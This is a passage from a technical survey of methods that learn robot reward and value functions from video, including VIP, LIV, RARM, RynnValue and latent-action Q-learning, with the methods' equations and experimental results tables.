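A robot needs accurate feedback on single steps, so Liu and colleagues sample pairs of nearby frames more often, choosing the gap between frames with probability inversely proportional to its length. In a clip of 100 frames, neighbouring frames make up about 19% of the sampled pairs, compared with 2% if every pair were equally likely.

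TimeRewarder was tested on ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 scripted robot videos for each. Together with a success signal, it gave the best results on nine of the ten tasks and nearly perfect success within 200,000 steps. It also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine. Removing the reversed pairs sharply reduced success on tasks where failed grasps are common. In one failed attempt, a robot made the motion of opening a window without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward both rewarded this, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when the robot made contact.

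There is less evidence on human video. For three tasks, the team filmed people doing a real-world version of the task, with 20 videos per task, and added a single video of the simulated robot. The human videos alone and the robot video alone both led to low success rates, but combining them led to much higher ones. The human videos seem to have supplied variety that one robot video lacked, but the model still needed video of the robot.

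Playing successful videos in reverse also cannot reproduce every kind of failure. A reversed video of a door being opened is a fair example of lost progress, but a reversed video of a cup being placed does not look like a cup being dropped.

### Rewarding only confident matches

The Reference-Anchored Reward Model takes its timestamps from one successful recording of the task. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, first train a network g to compare clips of five frames, using ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. For a clip a, clips from the same stretch of video are positives. Negatives come from other stretches, from other videos and from the same stretch played backwards. The loss is

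−log [ Σ exp(g(a, p)/0.1) / (Σ exp(g(a, p)/0.1) + Σ exp(g(a, n)/0.1)) ]

where p runs over the positives and n over the negatives.

During practice, RARM finds the part of the reference that best matches the robot's last few frames and notes that part's position on a scale from 0 to 1. It accepts the match only if the score is close to the best score that part gets when RARM compares the reference with itself. The robot receives a reward of 1 each time an accepted match is beyond its previous best position in that attempt, and 0 otherwise, including when it pauses or repeats earlier progress.

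The acceptance test strongly affects RARM's rewards. In a pair of cloth-folding attempts, one successful and one failed, RARM gave the failure half as much total reward as the success, while Robometer gave it 88% as much and GVL 97%. Without the test, RARM gave the failure 189% as much as the success.

On a real two-armed robot, the team compared three rewards over 90 practice attempts. The table gives successes in 30 trials.

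| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer's result on passing the container suggests that frequent feedback can be worse than none when the estimates are unreliable. RARM had one advantage in the comparison because it had a recording of the same robot succeeding at the same task. The comparison does not show that a recording of a person would work as a reference, and the team expects RARM to perform worse when the body or viewpoint changes a lot.

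RARM tolerates pauses by the robot, but a pause in the reference could still cause trouble. The motionless clips would span positions from 0.4 to 0.8, and a stationary robot could receive rewards several times from small changes in which clip matches best.

### Repeats, searches, undone steps and idle endings

Repeated motion causes a different kind of error, because the same picture belongs to two points in the task. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a hand passes through the same position on its way to a drawer and on its way back. That position is four steps from the goal the first time and one step the second, so a model given single pictures learns the average, 2.5. Along the whole sequence, the true distances are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the learned ones are 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0. A robot rewarded for reducing the learned distance would lose reward on two of its five correct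 steps.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a window of past frames so that it can tell the two visits apart. But a model that sees past frames may simply count them. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, ReWiND marks only the first frame's position in the sequence, which keeps the model from treating elapsed time as progress. A short window will not be enough for stirring or wiping, where dozens of visits look alike. RARM has the same weakness on cyclic tasks. Labels for separate stages can help when the repeats belong to different steps.

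Searching is harder to correct for. If a person opens three cupboards before finding a mug, scoring by time gives credit for opening the two wrong cupboards as well as the right one. An engineer can cut out the search, but then the footage doesn't show how to look for a mug.

When a person in a video undoes a step, the signal becomes weaker, and in some methods it reverses. Suppose someone screws a lid on crookedly, takes it off and screws it on again. A model trained only on forward pairs learns that unscrewing is progress too. TimeRewarder is also trained on reversed pairs, so it gets two forward examples of the lid going on and one example of the unscrewing in reverse, which looks the same but has the opposite label. If all three take equally long, the reward for screwing the lid on keeps the right sign but shrinks to a third. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026)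 presents a benchmark for such sequences and a model that keeps a memory across frames.

If the person idles after completing the task, the clip ends too late and the finished scene scores below 1. HOLD's subtraction corrects this for distances, and trimming the clip corrects it for progress labels.

### When later frames fit the instruction less well

Models that link pictures to words often rely on a stronger version of the assumption, that later frames should match the written instruction better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* that an action in everyday footage may end before the clip does, take detours or give way to something irrelevant. If the clip for "open the microwave" ends with the person wiping the counter, the model learns to treat the wiping as the best match for the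 instruction.

Their method, AcTOL (Action Temporal Coherence Learning), drops the requirement that the match should improve. It asks only that frames close together in time should match the instruction to a similar degree. For frames i and j and an instruction l, let

R(i, j) = −|sim(vᵢ, l) − sim(vⱼ, l)|

where v stands for a frame's features and sim for its similarity to the instruction. The ordering loss is −log [exp R(i, j) / Σ exp R(i, k)], with the sum over frames k at least as far from i in time as j is. A further loss keeps the features smooth. It draws a straight line between the features of two frames and penalises the frames in between for straying from it, most strictly near the ends and most loosely in the middle. The statistical model behind this is a Brownian bridge, a random path with both ends fixed.

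AcTOL keeps more of the assumption than it first appears to. If the ordering held perfectly, the first and last of any three frames would differ most in how well they match the instruction, so the middle frame's match would lie between theirs. The match could therefore only rise or only fall through the whole clip, though either direction is allowed. A detour breaks that pattern, and so does a pause, since identical frames four seconds apart cannot differ more than two moving frames one second apart.

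In simulated tests, robots that learned by imitation from five demonstrations did up to 49% better with AcTOL's features than with those of earlier methods. AcTOL also scored several real-world videos, and its scores followed the instructions well. Having a robot practise with those scores as its reward would be a harder test.

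## Learning how far a scene is from a goal image

HOLD learns distances from the number of frames between two images in a clip. Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), a baseline in several of the robot trials above, learns them from the rule that each frame should be about one step further from the goal than the next. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) derived this rule from reinforcement learning in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, even though human video contains no record of actions.

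### How the actions drop out

The derivation treats the filmed person as a learner trying to reach a goal. In a clip that ends with an open microwave, the last frame is the goal, and the person's unrecorded arm movements are the actions. The reward is −1 for every frame before the goal and 0 at the goal, so a faster route earns more. The problem is then to find the policy π that would collect the most reward while staying close to what people did on film:

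maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(oₜ, g)] − KL(d_π ‖ d_D)

Here o is an image and g is the goal image. d_π gives how often the policy encounters each image and takes each action there, and d_D gives the same frequencies for the footage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, KL, discourages behaviour that does not appear in the footage. An engineer cannot solve this problem directly, because the footage does not show which actions people took. Ma and colleagues substitute a placeholder for each missing action.

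They then solve for something else. The frequencies in d_π have to be consistent: visits to a scene must match the arrivals from earlier scenes plus the clips that start there, with later visits discounted. A standard technique in constrained optimisation attaches a price V(o, g) to each of these conditions. For any fixed set of prices, a formula gives the best frequencies, and substituting that formula leaves a problem in the prices alone, called the dual:

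minimise over V: (1 − γ) E[V(o₀, g)] + log E[exp(r(o, g) + γV(o′, g) − V(o, g))]

where o₀ is the first picture of a clip and o′ is the picture that follows o. The prices play the role of a value function. An action mattered only through the scene it led to, and the next frame of the video already shows that scene, so the dual needs no action labels. This step assumes that the same action in the same scene always has the same result. It fails where luck plays a part, as when a slippery lid comes off at the first attempt.

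### What the loss pulls together and pushes apart

VIP has no separate network for V. One network, φ, turns each picture into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the value is minus the straight-line distance between two such lists:

V(o, g) = −d(o), where d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

In the full derivation V minimises the dual while φ maximises it. Once V depends only on φ, the maximisation is all that remains, and writing it as a loss to minimise reverses the signs:

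L = (1 − γ) E[d(o₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o))]

These signs follow the paper's pseudocode. The equation in its main text wrongly reverses the signs of the last two distances.

The exponent is the temporal-difference error, which is a scene's distance as estimated from the next step minus the distance the network gives it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each step counts as 1. A frame one step from the goal should have distance 1, a frame two steps away 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and a frame three steps away 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. With these distances, the error for the third frame is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 − 2.71 = 0. If the network instead gives that frame a distance of only 1.5, the error is 1.21 and the exponential rises from 1 to about 3.4, so training pushes the frame away from the goal.

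The first term of the loss pulls the opening frame of a clip towards its final frame. The second pushes each intermediate frame away from the goal and pulls the next frame closer to the goal. VIP also adds pairs of frames from other videos to the second term, which pushes unrelated scenes away. Time-contrastive learning, by contrast, pulls together only frames that are close in time. Ma and colleagues compared the two on 100 simulated recordings of a sliding door. The time-contrastive distances rose and fell repeatedly on the way to the goal, whereas VIP's fell smoothly.

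Discounting also shrinks the differences in distance between scenes far from the goal. No distance can consistently exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example and 50 for VIP's setting of γ = 0.98. With VIP's setting, a frame 100 steps from the goal should have a distance of 43.4, and one 150 steps away should have a distance of 47.6. Those 50 steps change the distance less than the last five steps before the goal do, so the signal is weakest at the start of a long task.

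### What VIP achieved in 2022

Ma and colleagues trained VIP on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, each 10 to 150 frames long. They cut shorter stretches out of the clips at random and treated the last frame of each stretch as its goal. They note that a random stretch may not show one task from start to finish, so the person in the earlier frames may not be working toward what the last frame shows.

The simulated tests covered 12 kitchen tasks, each from three camera angles, with a goal picture for each. At every step, a standard planner tried 32 sequences of actions in the simulator and favoured those that ended nearest the goal picture, as measured by the image model. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks, more than any other image model. When the planner tried more sequences, VIP's success rate rose to about 45%, while several of the others got worse. A planner that tries more sequences is more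 likely to find scenes that score well but are no closer to completing the task, and VIP seems to have given good scores to fewer such scenes. The planner had an unusual advantage, however, because it could test each sequence in the simulator before acting.

The team also tried a simpler way to learn values from the same clips. Least-squares policy evaluation keeps the rule about neighbouring frames but minimises the squared error:

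E[(1 + γd(o′) − d(o))²]

This method estimates how long the filmed people took, not how quickly the task could be done. It beat all the earlier image models on the easier tasks, where the robot's hand began near the object, but did much worse than VIP on the harder ones. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to its loss not pulling the first and last frames together. That is plausible, but the two losses also penalise errors differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. When used as plain image features for imitation learning, the two performed almost equally, with 51.5% and 53.6% success.

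Ma and colleagues tested VIP on a real robot arm, using its reward to weight recordings for imitation, as in PROGRESSOR's robot test. Most tasks had about 20 demonstrations. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Plain copying, VIP features | Weighted by VIP | Plain copying, R3M features | Weighted by R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
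| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

A version of VIP trained only on the robot recordings failed every trial, so the human video helped. The size of the gain from weighting is harder to explain, because on three of the tasks VIP's reward affected the weighting as weakly as PROGRESSOR's did, at least if VIP's distances are on their intended scale. With ten trials per task, some of the difference may be due to chance. VIP did much worse in later trials where a robot practised using VIP's reward, such as the 2026 microwave comparison.

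### Goals in words

VIP needs someone to take a picture of the finished task. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement by training a second network, ψ, that maps written instructions into the same embedding space as the pictures. LIV can then measure the distance from a scene to a phrase such as "open the microwave".

LIV's loss adds one term to VIP's. For the last frame g of a clip and its description l, the term is

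−log [exp cos(φ(g), ψ(l)) / E exp cos(φ(g′), ψ(l))]

where cos is the cosine similarity and g′ ranges over the last frames of the clips in the batch. It pulls a final frame towards its own description and away from the others. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, learns from essentially the same term. Ma and colleagues show that the term also follows from VIP's loss if the goal is a phrase and every video is a single frame repeated.

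They started from CLIP's weights and trained on 90,000 segments of EPIC-KITCHENS. The resulting distances fell as people in new kitchen videos approached their goals. They often fell for robots too, although the training data included no robots. In one robot clip, the distance rose briefly in the middle, when the robot lifted a hat higher than it needed to.

Planning with these distances was much less successful. The table gives success rates for tasks stated in words, in two simulated environments. The last two rows give the rates after further training on labelled recordings from the same environments.

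| Model | Kitchen tasks | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
| LIV, human video only | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| CLIP, then LIV training on the environment | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| LIV, then LIV training on the environment | 20.0% | 55.2% |

The last two rows differ in whether the model first trained on human video, which added about 5 and 10 percentage points. Recordings from the robot's own environment added far more. These tests used simulated images, so the model probably also had to learn what the simulator looks like.

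### Comparing training objectives

In *VLD*, Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) tested several ways to learn distance on the same data. Their model, Visual Learned Distance, guides robots through buildings instead of handling objects. Given the current view and a picture taken at the destination, it estimates how many steps of about 25 centimetres lie between them. It also outputs a confidence c, and training maximises the likelihood of the true number of steps t under

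c · N(t; t̂, 4) + (1 − c) · N(t; t̂, 40)

where t̂ is the estimate and N is a normal distribution with the variance given last. On a pair of views with little in common, the model can lower c and pay a smaller penalty for a large error.

Milikic and colleagues measured how well each version put the frames of a route in order, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of frame pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 1 is a perfect ordering, and 0 is no better than guessing. The table gives τ in simulated homes that the models had not trained on.

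| Training objective | Up to 20 steps away | Up to 50 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with confidence | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Squared error in the number of steps | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| VIP's loss | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Quasimetric | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

VIP's loss did as well as plain step-counting at short range but worse at long range. This may be partly because of discounting and partly because distant views in a building often have nothing visible in common.

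A quasimetric is a distance that can differ between the two directions but never exceeds the length of a detour through a third point, as with shortest travel times. The straight-line distances in VIP and HOLD-C are the same in both directions. The quasimetric has the better theoretical justification, but surprisingly it gave the worst ordering here. Its training was unstable and tended to underestimate long distances.

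The choice of footage mattered at least as much as the loss. About 1,150 of the 3,000 training hours came from a simulated walker that always took the shortest path to an object. Most of the rest were videos of people strolling through cities. Trained on real video alone, the model predicted roughly the middle of the range for everything and scored 0.10 or less at every range in the main set of simulated homes. Milikic and colleagues attribute this to walking that was not aimed at any goal. Yet adding the same real footage to the simulated routes raised τ on real walking videos from 0.44 to 0.69 at 50 steps. The real footage therefore contained useful information, but the model could apparently extract it only when it also trained on goal-directed routes.

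### Predicting the seconds left

A progress estimate depends on where the clip starts. If a microwave door begins to move three seconds before the end of a six-second clip, that scene scores 0.5. In a 15-second clip that includes the walk across the kitchen, the same scene scores 0.8, although three seconds still remain. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the time remaining as the training label for a large vision-language model, which receives a text instruction and eight frames and predicts the seconds left at each frame.

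They trained it on more than 7,000 hours of recordings. Most show real or simulated robots, and about a fifth of the episodes are human video from EgoDex. The main danger was that the model would predict the answer from a frame's position in the sequence and ignore the picture. To prevent this, they picked frames at irregular intervals and scrambled or partly reversed their order.

Huang and colleagues tested whether RynnValue could rank failed, mediocre and successful robot attempts at tasks outside its training data. Its average τ was 0.704, compared with 0.292 for a version of Robometer trained on progress alone and 0.655 for the full Robometer, which also trains on comparisons between attempts. RynnValue's score fell to 0.159 without the scrambling and to 0.207 with evenly spaced frames. A version with the same precautions but normalised values instead of seconds scored 0.667, so most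 of the advantage over the progress-only model seems to come from these precautions rather than the switch to seconds. They did not test a version without the human video, so its contribution is unknown.

On four tasks, a real two-armed robot succeeded 72.5% of the time after practicing with RynnValue's reward and a success signal, compared with 52.5% for Robometer and 48.8% for the success signal alone. The gain over Robometer was smallest on placing a box in a drawer, at 70% against 65%. Huang and colleagues note that the camera images do not show whether a grip is secure.

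### What a goal picture leaves open

A goal image of an open microwave also shows the bowl on the counter, the evening light and perhaps a hand near the door, and nothing in it marks the door as the part that matters. A model that measures the distance between whole images may therefore reward a robot for matching the rest of the scene, as HOLD did in the puck-pushing task.

Using several pictures of the same result can help specify the goal. In VIP's real-robot trials, the goal was the average of the network's outputs for the last frames of all the demonstrations. Averaging partly cancels details that varied between frames, such as where the melon lay, but keeps whatever they shared, including the camera angle and the arm's final position, whether or not it matters. VIP's goal pictures came from the robot's own surroundings, and Ma and colleagues did not test pictures from elsewhere.

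A still image cannot show some goals. Soup looks much the same before and after two minutes in the microwave, and a disinfected counter looks like a tidy one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that VIP cannot handle tasks that require particular intermediate steps. Words can state such requirements without specifying incidental details such as the lighting or the bowl, but they are vague in other ways. For example, "Open the microwave" does not specify how far. In RynnValue, that depends on when the training data counts each task as complete, which is often the end of the recording.

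Even a place can be hard to specify with a picture. When Visual Learned Distance guided a simulated robot, 28% of its failures in one set of homes were near matches, where the robot usually stopped in the wrong place because the view resembled the goal picture. In a second set, the goal pictures were taken facing random directions, and 9% of failures involved a picture that was ambiguous or showed little useful information.

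### The filmed person's route and the shortest one

A distance learned from the time remaining in human videos can accurately predict what people will do next but still be a poor guide to what the task requires. Suppose ten clips each show a person's hand beside a microwave handle. In nine of them, the person wipes the handle before pulling, and the door is open eight seconds later. In the tenth, the person pulls at once and the door is open in three. A model trained by least squares gives this moment a distance of 7.5 seconds, although the door can be opened in three. If a scene with a cloth on the handle has a distance of six seconds, a robot rewarded for reducing the distance gains 1.5 seconds of reward by putting a cloth there.

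VIP's dual problem favours the faster route, within the limits of what people did in the videos. The loss that Ma and colleagues minimise favours the slower route because its signs are reversed. Suppose a scene sometimes leads to a frame at distance 1 from the goal and sometimes to one at distance 5. With γ = 0.9, these continuations imply distances of 1.9 and 5.5 for the scene. If the network estimates the midpoint, 3.7, the exponents are −1.8 and 1.8, and the slow continuation has about 37 times the influence of the fast one. The two versions agree when everyone takes the same direct route. Ma and colleagues assume something close to this when they describe the people in the videos as near-optimal.

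A method can also combine the quick parts of different recordings to estimate values better than any single person demonstrated, but averaging the time left is not enough to do this. Visual Learned Distance avoided much of the problem by taking its goal-directed examples from a program that computes shortest paths, but no such program exists for cooking or tidying.

People also don't always want the fastest route. Someone carrying a full bowl of soup, for example, walks slowly to avoid spilling it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that RynnValue's labels assume people roughly minimise time, and they suggest also accounting for energy, safety and precision. Timestamps don't measure these, so their labels would have to come from another source.

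## Learning values when the actions are missing

A model trained to predict the time left in human videos learns how long people took, including their detours. Suppose that in 100 clips a person walks through the same kitchen doorway and ends up with the microwave open. In 20 of them the person goes straight across the floor, which takes two steps, and in the other 80 the person goes round the table, which takes six. At the doorway, the model learns to predict 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 steps left, although the best route takes two.

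A robot already in the doorway could still choose well, because the scenes further along each route have the right costs. The error leads to bad choices before the robot reaches the doorway. A spot in the hall one step before the doorway gets a learned cost of 6.2, although it is only three steps from the microwave. A robot would therefore prefer a spot that is five steps away by another route.

With action labels, Q-learning avoids this error. It learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s by training it towards

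r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward and the maximum runs over the actions possible in the next state s′. Once the data contain a fast route, the slow ones no longer drag the value down. But video has no a. As Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022), in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, point out, an engineer who gives every transition the same label leaves nothing to maximise over. Q-learning then returns the worth of whatever the recorded people did, which for the doorway is 5.2 again.

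### Inventing labels for the actions

Chang and colleagues' method, Latent Action Q-learning, infers the missing labels from the pictures. A latent action is a label for the unseen cause of the change between two frames. The method starts with a network f that predicts the next frame from the present frame o and one label â out of a small set. For each pair of neighbouring frames, the training loss is

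min over â: ‖f(o, â) − o′‖²

so each pair goes to whichever label gives the best prediction, and the network then improves its predictions for the pairs it has under that label. No single prediction can match both the people who walk straight on and those who turn towards the table, so the two groups tend to end up under different labels. Ordinary Q-learning follows, with the labels in place of actions, and the value of a scene is the highest Q over its labels. The doorway then gets its correct cost of two steps. The method still needs a reward, but somebody can supply that cheaply by marking the frames where the microwave is open.

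The labels do not have to match the real actions one to one. Chang and colleagues call a set of labels a refinement of the real actions if it meets two conditions in every state. Each label must have the same probabilities of each next state and reward as some real action, and each real action must have at least one such label. They prove that Q-learning on a refinement finds the same optimal values as Q-learning on the real actions.

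The proof converts any policy over real actions into an equally good policy over labels, and vice versa. If a policy walks straight on 30% of the time, the matching policy assigns a total probability of 30% to the labels that mean "straight on". The two sets of policies therefore reach the same values, including the same best value. Duplicate labels do not affect this, because copying an option does not change the maximum. A label can also mean different actions in different places, such as the doorway and the counter.

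The theorem does not hold if one label covers actions with different effects. Chang and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. The recorded agent mostly followed the edges, and in the interior it moved away from the goal 90% of the time. They ran Q-learning on 20,000 of its attempts with four sets of labels. The true actions gave the optimal values, and so did a set that randomly split each action into four labels. Using the same label for every action gave the values of the recorded agent's own behaviour, and a set in which half the labels were random also gave wrong values. With either of these last two sets, an agent that always moved to the neighbouring square with the highest value sometimes went the wrong way.

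They then compared values from inferred labels with values from true actions in five environments. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of values put all the states in the same order. The last column compares values from two separate runs that both used true actions, so it is roughly the best score we could expect from a method.

| Environment | One label for everything | Latent actions | True actions |
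|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.093 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Freeway, an Atari game | 0.886 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
| 3D navigation in scanned buildings | 0.641 | 0.927 | 0.991 |
| Maze with continuous movement | 0.673 | 0.844 | 0.851 |
| Simulated kitchen robot | 0.858 | 0.905 | 0.901 |

Q-learning with true actions was unstable in the kitchen, so the reference there was a hand-written score based on the angle of the microwave door and the gripper's distance from its handle.

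The navigation data came from an agent that preferred the further of two goals. Chang and colleagues scored routes by success and by closeness to the shortest path, where 1 is perfect. Routes based on values learned with a single label scored 0.53, and latent actions raised the score to 0.82. An earlier method reached 0.95, but it first needed 40,000 steps of interaction to learn what the real actions looked like.

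In Freeway, where the recorded play was fairly purposeful, a single label did nearly as well as latent actions. The same may hold for short clips of people opening microwaves, since most people reach fairly directly for the handle. The method can help more with long footage of less purposeful behavior. However, none of these five environments involved video of people, and a person in a kitchen can take far more than the eight actions that the method's labels usually distinguished.

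### Judging each step by a possible intention

Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, used no action labels. Their intention-conditioned value function, V(s, s₊, z), takes the present scene s, a possible outcome s₊ and an intention z. It estimates how likely the outcome is if someone in scene s acts in the best way to achieve z, giving less weight to outcomes reached later. For a person standing at the counter whose intention is an open microwave, the outcome "light on inside the microwave" should have a high value, because the light comes on when the door opens. The same outcome should have a low value if the intention is a glass of water.

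In practice, an intention is a frame from the dataset that someone could aim to reach, and the model encodes it as a learned representation called the latent intention. The method does not require knowing what the filmed person actually wanted.

The model is a product of three parts,

V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

where φ(s) and ψ(s₊) are lists of numbers and T(z) is a square matrix. This form makes φ useful for tasks that nobody chose in advance. If a new task gives reward r(s₊) for each outcome, the value of a scene is the sum of r(s₊)V(s, s₊, z) over all outcomes. Since φ(s) does not depend on the outcome, it comes out of the sum:

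φ(s)ᵀ T(z) Σ r(s₊) ψ(s₊)

A robot that already has φ therefore needs to learn only one weight for each number in φ. Ghosh and colleagues also show that if the product is slightly inaccurate, the error in the new task's value is proportionally small.

To learn what the best behaviour for z would achieve, the model has to work out which recorded steps served z. It uses the advantage,

A = r_z(s) + γV(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z)

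where r_z(s) is 1 if s is the intended scene and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a scene five steps from an open microwave has a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the next frame is two steps from the goal, A is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.14, so the step was a good one for somebody who wanted the microwave open. If the next frame is six steps away, A is −0.11. That same step may have a positive advantage for sitting down at the table, so one clip provides examples for many intentions.

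Training reduces the square of the temporal-difference error, weighted by whether the step served the intention. The loss is

|α − 1(A < 0)| × (V(s, s₊, z) − 1(s = s₊) − γV(s′, s₊, z))²

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and the V for the next scene comes from a slowly updated copy of the network. With α = 0.9, steps that served the intention get a weight of 0.9 and the others get 0.1. This weighting produces what statisticians call an expectile. For the doorway, the estimate m settles where the two pulls balance:

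0.2 × 0.9 × (m − 2) = 0.8 × 0.1 × (6 − m)

which gives m ≈ 3.2. That is much closer to the best cost than 5.2 is, but not equal to it. An α of 0.99 would give about 2.2, and the estimate approaches 2 as α approaches 1. The result also depends on how common the good route is. If only one person in 100 went straight across, α = 0.9 would give about 5.7, whereas Q-learning with a separate label for that route would still give 2.

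Ghosh and colleagues tested φ as a starting point for agents that then learned from a smaller set of recordings with actions and rewards. In one test, the agents pushed blocks into a zone, and the videos showed only agents with different bodies. Only their features led to good performance, though VIP's features worked when the bodies matched. In another test, they collected about 90 minutes of YouTube footage for each of four Atari games, including one video filmed by pointing a phone at the screen. Their features gave the best final scores in three of the games.

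They also trained a version that modelled only the recorded behaviour and no other intentions. It did worse in large mazes but not in medium ones, which suggests that modelling other intentions matters most when the goal is far away.

### Telling a good choice from good luck

Now suppose that everyone in the 100 clips pulls the handle in the same way, without detours, but the latch is sticky and gives after two steps in 20 clips and after six in the other 80. The true expected number of steps is now 5.2, because the robot cannot control when the latch gives. The expectile still gives 3.2, because the timings are the same as before. Latent Action Q-learning gives 2, because it assigns the two-step pulls their own label and treats that label as an action the robot can choose.

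Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this optimism bias but report that it was not a major problem in their experiments. Chang and colleagues made their grid unpredictable by having it sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. The learned values became too high, but by a similar amount everywhere, so the best move in each square stayed the same. Chang and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can always avoid the error if it knows only which transitions are possible. Their proof uses two small worlds with identical sets of transitions. In one, an action always finishes the task from the starting state, and in the other it does so one time in ten. With γ = 0.9, the starting state is worth 1 in the first world and 0.91 in the second, but a deterministic method receives the same data from both, so it must give the same value for both and be wrong about at least one.

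Knowing who is in each clip can help. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video in which a television keeps changing channel. The set may be broken, or someone out of view may have a remote control. Footage of one viewer cannot settle this, but if the channel changes much more often for some viewers than for others, and the television is the same, the viewers must be causing some of the changes. For a person e in scene o, the chance of each next scene o′ is

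p(o′ | o, e) = Σ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o)

with the sum over hidden actions a. The effects of the actions, p(o′ | o, a), are the same for everyone, and only the habits πₑ differ.

Suppose Anna and Ben use the same microwave, and the latch gives after two steps in 90% of Anna's clips and 10% of Ben's, and after six steps in the rest. Schur's method picks the explanation in which the actions differ least, which here is that one way of pulling works quickly 90% of the time and another 10%. A robot that copied the better pull could expect to need 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 steps. This estimate is exact only if Anna always pulls one way and Ben always pulls the other. If each of them sometimes uses both, the real difference between the pulls is larger.

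Schur proves that the method recovers the actions, though not their names, when people's habits differ enough and each action has a distinct effect. A few recordings with real action labels can supply the names. The proof assumes that the number of actions is known and that a person's identity affects the next scene only through what the person does. Footage from people's own homes breaks the second assumption, because Ben's latch may be stiffer than Anna's. Factory footage such as Egocentric-10K may suit the method better. The dataset identifies workers and factories by number and averages about 25 workers per factory, although workers in the same factory may not use the same machines.

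### From Ego4D to a real robot

Bhateja, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training*, applied intention-conditioned values to video of people. Their system, V-PTR, trains in three phases:

1. It learns an intention-conditioned value function from the same subset of Ego4D that VIP used.
2. It keeps the image network and continues training on 150,000 recorded steps of a robot arm doing various jobs in toy kitchens, with actions and rewards. A cautious form of Q-learning keeps the values of untried actions low.
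3. It fine-tunes on ten demonstrations of the target task, which a person gives by remote control in a toy kitchen that is new to the system.

The table gives successes on the real arm. The version without human video skips the first phase, and the version without varied robot data skips the second. The VIP version uses VIP's image network, followed by the same Q-learning.

| Test | V-PTR | No human video | No varied robot data | VIP |
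|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pick-and-place tasks | 24 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| The same with unfamiliar clutter | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Taking unfamiliar objects from a bowl | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Opening a microwave | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Not tested | 2 of 12 |
| Sweeping beans | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | Not tested | 5 of 12 |

The pick-and-place results are strong evidence that the human video helped, but only when combined with the robot data. Five microwave successes against VIP's two could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference in sweeping. When Bhateja and colleagues described the tasks in words, V-PTR opened the microwave nine times out of 12, while the version without human video still never opened it. All the methods they tested remained sensitive to changes in camera angle and the height of the work surface.

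V-PTR uses human video only to initialise the robot's image network, and the rewards come from the robot recordings. Dashora, Ghosh and Levine (2025), in *ViVa*, used the learned value itself as feedback. They set both the outcome and the intention to the goal picture g and gave the robot

r(s, a) + V(s, g)

at every step. As in VIP, each step before the goal costs 1, so V is roughly minus the discounted number of steps left, and the robot's penalty grows with its distance from the goal. This is not potential-based shaping, so the guarantee about the best behaviour does not apply. Dashora and colleagues tried the potential-based form and found that its returns varied more.

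Dashora and colleagues trained the value function on about 3,000 hours of Ego4D with α = 0.9, then on recordings from the simulator in which the robot would practise. For a pick-and-place task, the Ego4D training roughly doubled performance when there was little simulator data, and helped less as that data increased. Values learned from Ego4D alone guided the robot poorly. In a simulated kitchen, about 1,000 failed attempts at opening a cabinet were enough data for the simulator stage of training, and the robot tended to learn faster if the value function had also been trained on Ego4D. The researchers did not test the method on a real robot. They warn that a wrong value can lead the robot into scenes that the model mistakes for ones near the goal.

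The two projects also differ on the product form. Ghosh and colleagues found that a single unrestricted network estimated the values more accurately than the product form but gave less useful features. Dashora and colleagues needed accurate values rather than features, and they chose the unrestricted network.

### Improving on clumsy recordings

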